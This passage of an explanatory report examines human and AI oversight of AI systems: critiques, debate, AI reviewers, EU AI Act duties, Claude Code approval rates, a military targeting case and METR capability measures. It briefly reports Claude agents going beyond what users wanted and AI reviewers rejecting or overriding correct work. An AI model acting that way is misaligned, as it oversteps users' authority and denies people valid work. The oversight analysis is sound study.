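The benefit did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and the full critique with its verdict and confidence score made people less accurate. An organisation that introduces such a tool would have to keep testing whether it helps.

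Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed people the model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Human accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% the model achieved alone. The gain was 17.4 points where the model's answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants had mostly learned to adopt good suggestions rather than to do an overseer's main job of catching bad ones.

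A critique can also draw attention away from faults it does not mention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports signs from a feasibility study that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors consider. Some researchers have tried adding a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests this may help because people are often better at comparing two things than at rating one, though this explanation is untested.

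People who do their own research can still misjudge a model's answers. In a study reported in *Confirmation bias*, participants checked a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* also re-examined an earlier success for human-AI teams and found that people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

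### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can follow the decisive exchange without knowing the whole subject.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

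Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one answer and the judge could question it. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is a modest result when guessing gives 50%. The percentages imply about 90 judges, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because the researchers told it to defend the wrong answer half of the time. In ordinary use, a person might do better by believing a model that is usually right. Debate is most useful when people have reason to doubt that the model will answer honestly.

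Combining several judges' votes helped, but having the judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing. When the researchers weighted the combined votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who were at least 85% sure were right three times out of four, though only 28% of judgements were that confident.

Other results are less encouraging. Jain and colleagues also found that showing some participants two opposing AI arguments about each sentence did not improve their accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests of four oversight games. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

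### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

Many organisations have one AI system check another instead of using a human judge. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors (10% × 10%) get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get through.

Most real pairs fall in between. Suppose that every model of a certain type misses the same 5% of errors, and that each reviewer of that type misses another 5% by chance. Two reviewers then miss about 5.3% of all errors, and a hundred would still miss 5%, because adding reviewers reduces only the chance misses.

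The same applies when a model checks its own work. If it misread a contract because it misunderstood a legal term, a fresh copy is likely to misunderstand the term too. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores agreed with each other far more than with human reviewers' scores, which suggests that even models from different companies share some tendencies.

Carro and colleagues tested AI judges as well as people, and found that mixing models helps. When panels of seven judges discussed a debate after it ended, the accuracy of mixed panels rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while that of panels made up of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

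People and AI systems make different mistakes, which is a reason to keep people involved. In Xu and colleagues' tests, people were better at spotting manipulation and familiar kinds of fraud, while the model was better at technical threats. But people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably show which ones. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

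### When AI reviewers reject correct work

AI reviewers can also report faults that do not exist. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues analysed 4,551 judgements by five AI reviewers. Each reviewer saw a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, a set of customer reviews and another AI system's recommendation. Half of the recommendations were correct, and the rest broke exactly one criterion.

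The researchers varied how much work the recommending system appeared to have done. Some recommendations came alone and others with a record of the steps the system had supposedly taken. The fullest record listed a double-check of a criterion, and that entry was false when the recommendation didn't meet the criterion. The customer reviews and the recommendation stayed the same.

The reviewers caught more than 99% of the errors whatever the record said, even when it was false. But they also rejected more of the correct recommendations as the record grew, from an average of 39% across the five reviewers with no record to 60% with the fullest one. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones barely changed, so they had simply become more inclined to reject recommendations.

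Labelling each customer review with its restaurant's name reduced the problem. The table shows the share of correct recommendations that the three most affected models rejected.

| AI reviewer | No labels, no record | No labels, fullest record | Labels, no record | Labels, fullest record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

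Without labels, about 60% of the mistaken rejections cited the difficulty of matching reviews to restaurants. Adding labels eliminated that complaint, but rejections still rose with a longer record. Some reviewers counted any criterion as failed if no customer had confirmed it. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. Without labels, their rejection rates rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

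These false alarms create work for whoever has to review them. If 1,000 recommendations include ten bad ones, rejecting 60% of the correct ones sends 594 back for another look, compared with 386 at 39%. Qwen3-Next's confidence scores were about as high when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so they could not have been used to filter out the mistakes. The study covered only 19 restaurant tasks, and the evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible.

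AI reviewers did far worse when they had to find the evidence themselves. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 machine learning papers. One error changed a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but left the correct figure elsewhere. Two AI reviewers found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims. When asked for an ordinary review, they found none of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend.

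Giving the models the papers' figures made them miss more errors and give higher scores. Half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway. Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are much weaker than the current leading models, and Alharbi did not test how many of the same errors human reviewers would find. But the large gain from a brief instruction suggests that the models could detect some errors they had not looked for.

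An AI reviewer does more damage if it can overrule the work it checks. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave two small open-weight models proposals for policy problems that had a known best answer. When the proposal was already the best one, each model replaced it with a worse one in 85 of 96 cases. In a follow-up test that offered an explicit option to keep the proposal, one model kept all 48 correct proposals, but the other replaced all 48.

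Ali then let a reviewer change a proposal only if the reviewer named the rule it broke and supplied a replacement that obeyed that rule. An ordinary program verified both claims. No correct proposal changed, and the reviewers still made nearly all of the repairs to proposals that broke a rule. However, they could no longer improve proposals that obeyed every rule but were not optimal. On a second set of problems, about choosing public projects, this lowered the share of such proposals that ended up optimal by 51 percentage points for one model and 87.5 for the other.

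## The difference between oversight and approval

Even when software or another AI system does most of the checking, organisations usually ask a person to approve the result. An approval is easy to record, but it is oversight only if the person could have found a fault and stopped the action. That depends on five conditions:

- Information: the person can see what the action will do, along with any evidence that would reveal a fault.
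- Time: they have as long as a careful check of that kind of action takes.
- Skill: they would recognise the fault if they looked straight at it.
- Authority: they can stop the action, and their refusal takes effect.
- Detection: in ordinary working conditions, they notice faults often enough to matter.

Sign-off is only nominal approval if the reviewer lacks the necessary information, time or authority. Suppose a bank's AI system recommends refusing loans and an officer confirms each refusal. An officer who sees only a credit score lacks information. An officer with 200 files a day has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little if a proper check takes ten minutes. If a manager routinely reverses the officer's objections, the officer lacks authority.

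The bank can measure all of this by timing reviews, checking what happened to past objections and planting files with known mistakes. Detection needs its own test because a person can meet the other four conditions and still miss mistakes. How much detection is enough depends on the harm. If ten wrong refusals reach the officer each week, catching eight leaves two customers to appeal, while catching one leaves nine and provides very little protection for the salary the bank pays.

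Romanchuk and Bondar point out that an approval log looks the same whether a reviewer studied a change or only saw that the automated tests had passed. The results of a review are better evidence of how carefully it was done. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

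### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The companies must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias.

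When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, migration and border authorities.

Organisations that use a high-risk system also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

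Together the two articles cover information, skill and authority fairly well. Neither mentions time, although "support" could be read to include it, and neither requires a particular detection rate. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for a required rate. The physicians who did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors had all completed 20 hours of AI training.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter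 into force*. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

### Whom oversight rules protect

Ben Green, a US scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules of this kind can do harm. They rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. The promise of a human reviewer still reassures officials and the public, so an agency may adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

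Green would put the burden on the institution by requiring an agency to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and then submit it to democratic review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising alternative to relying on individual overseers.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure without having had meaningful control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The loan officer with two and a half minutes per file is in this position, because the officer's name is on every refusal. Romanchuk and Bondar call the same situation a "responsibility vacuum", in which nobody has both the authority to approve a decision and the capacity to understand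 it, while Elish emphasizes that someone is blamed anyway.

The best defence of Article 14 is that it requires more than a signature. A bank that gave its officers 20 seconds per file would struggle to show that they could oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could use the logs to help prove they couldn't. Without such a rule, the bank could remove the officers, leaving nobody to stop a bad refusal.

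This defence depends on enforcement. If regulators ask for measured catch rates, the article could force companies to fix reviews that do not work. If they accept an organisation chart and a training certificate instead, Green's criticism applies in full. The Act does not prevent regulators from asking for the stronger evidence, but it does not clearly require them to.

### Approving an agent's permission requests

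Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped checking. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

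The testers could read the command, take their time, and stop it with one click. If the danger was as clear as Anthropic describes, most of them also had the skill to recognise it. They met these four conditions but did not meet the detection condition, so their approvals were nominal. The test environment may have made them less careful than they would be with their own files. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check.

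That check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it let through. Using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%, so on this evidence human review added almost nothing.

An earlier version of the automated check missed 17% of 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, does not authorise overwriting its shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who did review every action carefully.

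Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them for whole tasks, but 3% of its permission requests. Some of the rejected plans were surely rejected as a matter of taste, and Anthropic did not test whether users would notice a dangerous plan. Still, users see plans less often than permission requests, and a plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command may not.

### A thousand targets in a day

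When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven, built by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). The AI Act excludes military systems, so Article 14 would not cover such a system even in Europe.

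Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day in a single queue would mean one every 86 seconds. The number of reviewers is not public, but if 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners can also review a target long before a war begins. The rate alone therefore does not show that anyone approved strikes without enough time. Some more direct evidence comes from Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which reports that officials told Bloomberg the order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets.

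One strike that day hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, killing about 120 children. Accounts of the total number of deaths range from 156 to nearly 200. The building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a wall had separated it from the base for about a decade.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

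US leaders have disputed that the United States was at fault. President Trump at first blamed Iran, then said in June that we might never know who was responsible. The head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, described the school as an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. Several independent investigations concluded that an American Tomahawk missile had hit the school. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its own findings.

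There is a separate dispute about AI's role. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials also blamed people rather than AI, because people had supplied Maven with stale data. These accounts can all be true, since the software may have worked as Palantir intended while staff relied on it for a check it did not perform.

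On the published evidence, the approval of this strike failed the information condition. The analyst knew that the site had changed but had no power to stop a strike, and the warning never reached the commanders who had that power. This is a responsibility vacuum. Romanchuk and Bondar attribute the vacuum they describe to the volume of decisions, but a missing link between two databases could have caused this one at any volume.

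The remaining conditions are harder to assess. Staff skilled enough to read the images clearly existed, but according to ProPublica, Central Command had cut its ten-person team for reducing civilian harm to one, and later refilled only a handful of posts. Central Command did vet targets before the war, so the vetting either missed the school or did not cover it. How many other errors reviewers caught across the whole campaign is unknown, and cannot be inferred from one terrible miss.

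### Limits in advance and audits afterwards

People can oversee an AI's work without approving every action by setting limits before it starts and auditing a sample of it later. Claude Code's auto mode works partly this way. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, since users can inspect and undo the edits. An automated check examines riskier actions, and a person has to step in after it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session.

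| Condition | Approving each action | Limits set in advance | Audit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Often one step without its context | Only the risks that people foresee | Fullest, because it includes the outcome |
| Time | Shrinks as volume grows | Enough, because people set them once | Enough for a sample |
| Skill | To judge every kind of action | To foresee what could go wrong | To recognise what went wrong |
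| Authority to stop the action | Yes | Yes, if a rule covers it | No, only later actions |
| Detection | 13.6% in Anthropic's test | High for what the rules cover, none for the rest | Good for common faults, poor for rare ones |

The authority row matters most for actions that nobody can undo, because those need limits that apply beforehand. After an audit, someone can restore a deleted file if there is a backup, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. Targeting staff were using images of the Minab site that nobody had updated for seven years. A rule that blocked any target whose images were more than a year old would have delayed the strike until someone looked at newer ones.

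That rule would have required a lot of work. The Los Angeles Times reported that when US intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand North Korean targets in 2017, updating the essential information alone took more than a year. A less demanding rule would have a computer compare each target with public maps and send any mismatch to a person. The Pentagon introduced an AI project along these lines in June 2026.

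Audits are still needed to show whether the limits work. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had questioned, and AI that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster.

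Limits also give people time to properly consider the actions that still need approval. If an agent asks for permission 500 times a day and its user spends ten seconds on each request, that adds up to 83 minutes, mostly of clicking. If limits settle all but ten of those requests, the user can spend about eight minutes on each in the same total time. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already divides the work this way, using auto mode for coding but reviewing each action when the agent's work affects other teams.

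Someone still has to answer for the 490 actions that no person approved. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making people responsible for whole batches or systems instead of single decisions. The person responsible for a week of an agent's work could examine the limits, read the audit results and shut the agent down if too many errors got through. Unlike a reviewer who signs every request, that person could realistically meet all five conditions, provided the limits prevent irreversible mistakes.

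## What measures of AI progress show

How closely people need to watch an agent depends on what it can do, and estimates of its abilities vary enormously with the measure used. By November 2026, there was good evidence that the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. There was also evidence that agents inside two leading AI companies were reliable only on tasks of about 9 to 16 minutes. These figures differ in the success rate required, the tasks covered and whose working time is counted, so a claim about "AI progress" is ambiguous unless it names the measure.

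A forecast such as "AI will be twice as good in a year" can't be right or wrong until someone specifies what has to double. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same increase in warmth. A higher score usually indicates a better model, so existing measures can rank models, but they are much less reliable for judging how much better one model is than another.

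### Benchmark scores and their ceiling

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to astronomy, has become less useful for measuring progress as scores have neared its practical maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score above 93% legitimately.

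MMLU scores rose 42.5 points in three years and then 3.8 points in the next two. Over roughly the same two years, the length of programming task that leading models could complete rose from about 4 minutes to at least 40. Someone who followed only MMLU would have missed this increase and might have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

Researchers respond by writing harder tests. On one of these, Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026. But nobody can add this gain to the earlier one on MMLU, because the two tests have no common scale.

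### Combined indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the ceiling by combining many benchmarks. Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, using models that have taken several of the same tests. If two models both score 92% on an easy test but 15% and 40% on a hard one, the index separates them mainly by their scores on the hard test. Epoch can add harder tests later without starting a new scale.

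A point on the index means little by itself. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points goes with a doubling in the length of tasks a model completes 80% of the time. By this rule, a model with a ten-point lead would complete tasks four times as long at the same success rate. The rule comes from models that testers have measured on both the index and task length, and it may not hold for stronger ones.

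### How to build a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated a time horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

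METR builds the estimate in four steps:

1. It pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need 2, 4 and 8 hours, the task's length is 4 hours, which is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a fail.
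3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the success rates. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of task length, so going from 1 hour to 2 covers the same distance as going from 10 to 20.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The people whom METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR (2026) gives the curve in a form equivalent to:

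chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any value of β.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, and agents usually finish several times faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

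### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

A success rate of 50% means one success for every failure, or odds of 1. A rate of 80% means four successes for every failure, or odds of 4. Rearranging the curve gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon = h / odds<sup>1/β</sup>

If the natural logarithm of the odds of success falls by 0.6 each time task length doubles, β is 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours then has an 80% horizon of 27 / 4<sup>1.155</sup> = 27 / 4.96, or about 5.4 hours. The same curve gives much shorter horizons at higher success rates.

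| Success rate | Odds | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 9 | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 99 | 8 minutes |

The slope of 0.6 is only an illustration. With a slope of 0.4, the 80% horizon would be 2.4 hours, and with a slope of 1 it would be 10.3 hours. Measured gaps between the 50% and 80% horizons have also been large. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

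The row for 99% is an extrapolation that METR declines to make, because testing it would take many more very short tasks. The 80% figure isn't a separate measurement either. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit the data at its top and bottom separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore appear to get worse at the 80% level.

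A model's 50% horizon can also fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. When METR changed all of its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours because the curve became steeper. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included results on longer and more open-ended tasks. It reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier doubling time of seven months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat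 the skilled people who had attempted them.

METR needed new tasks because models had begun to solve the hardest ones in the old set. The longest of those took people about 30 hours, and METR warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays them at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it.

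Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that they were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

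One likely reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding success. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics. A computer can't quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice. The 27-hour figure therefore comes from the kind of work that best suits current training and that people can check most easily.

### Which of the numbers are firm

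METR's error ranges are wide. Lee notes that its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task could move that model's estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The old set had only about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and METR says the resulting error is often a factor of two in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 13.5 to 54 hours.

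The choice of tasks also affects results for individual models. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public tasks in machine learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

Measurements of how long humans take on each task add more uncertainty. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Because the data are noisy, the lengths of the tasks that look longest are often overestimated. METR estimates that correcting for this would lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

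*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in those human times as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

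The doubling time is more reliable because it depends only on ratios. If every task really took 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, a rise from 1 hour to 27 would become a rise from 2.3 hours to 62, which is still 27-fold. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time, and it could arise if more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. Suppose METR's one-hour tasks are timed correctly, but its 27-hour tasks would take a typical professional 54 hours. Growth over the same period would then be 54-fold, and the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 3.0. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

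Changing the tasks can also change the estimated doubling time. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although both estimates covered much the same period.

A constant doubling time need not mean constant progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows that four growth models fit METR's earlier data about equally well but give very different forecasts, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence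 that progress has sped up.

### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI has published estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without human intervention. The table compares these rates, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, with the illustrative 27-hour curve's predictions for the middle of each task-length range.

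| Length of task | Predicted by the 27-hour curve | OpenAI, March 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 88% | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 79% | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. Between August and October, the success rate was 69% for communication tasks, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

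Naam estimates from such data that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. Horizons predicted from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

A rough calculation from the table gives a similar result for OpenAI. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The 16-minute estimate is fragile because it is far shorter than the task lengths used to fit the curve.

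The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. In seven months, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research tasks grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. The figures at both success rates support Naam's argument that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, but the 80% figures support it much more strongly.

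### How comparable the two kinds of measure are

Naam says charts based on METR's measure give a wrong picture of the real world. But part of the gap arises because the two measures count hours differently. METR times people who are new to the task, and advises reading its two-hour tasks as work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project may need far less time, and Naam mentions estimates of up to a tenfold difference. At that extreme, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would count as 160 minutes on METR's scale, which would shrink OpenAI's gap from 33-fold to about threefold. Google's gap would shrink to about fourfold.

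The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark figure. A gap of 33 times implies an 80% horizon of nearly 9 hours, which Naam derived from the index instead of from a direct test. With the illustrative figure of 5.4 hours, the gap would be about 20 times before adjusting for familiarity.

The standard for success also differs, because a computer can score METR's tasks, while a researcher needs work that is good enough to use. In a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers found that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a well-known benchmark's automated tests. If people could use only half of the work that passed, agents' success rate could not exceed 50% even if they passed every test, so they would have no 80% horizon.

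Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer could score every task in the original set, none involved other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource or penalized a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many knowledge workers. These differences are a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's job. The trend still means something, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different absolute levels, and OpenAI's own success rates are rising too.

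The company figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they probably delegate harder ones as agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is. Still, OpenAI's success rates are more useful to a manager deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a three-hour research job. METR's measure is better for comparing models released years apart, because METR tests them on many of the same tasks.

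### Freelance projects and hand-graded work

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work than either. It tests AI agents on real, paid freelance projects, and an agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

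The score rose more than 16-fold in about a year, but that does not mean the best agent is 16 times as capable. A project with one serious flaw scores the same as an empty file, so a modest improvement can turn many near misses into successes at once. The same rule may have hidden progress while scores were close to zero. If a client hired Claude Fable 5.2 for such projects, about 59% of the results would fall short of a professional's, and the client would have to work out which ones.

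Epoch AI graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Measured against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two models roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, so the index does not reflect this 17-point difference.

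Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble picking out the most important findings. An automatic test would rarely detect these faults, and the models were also poor at judging them, since they rated their own output above better work by people. However, work from one organisation is a narrow sample, and hand grading depends partly on the graders' taste.

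## How people misjudge exponential growth

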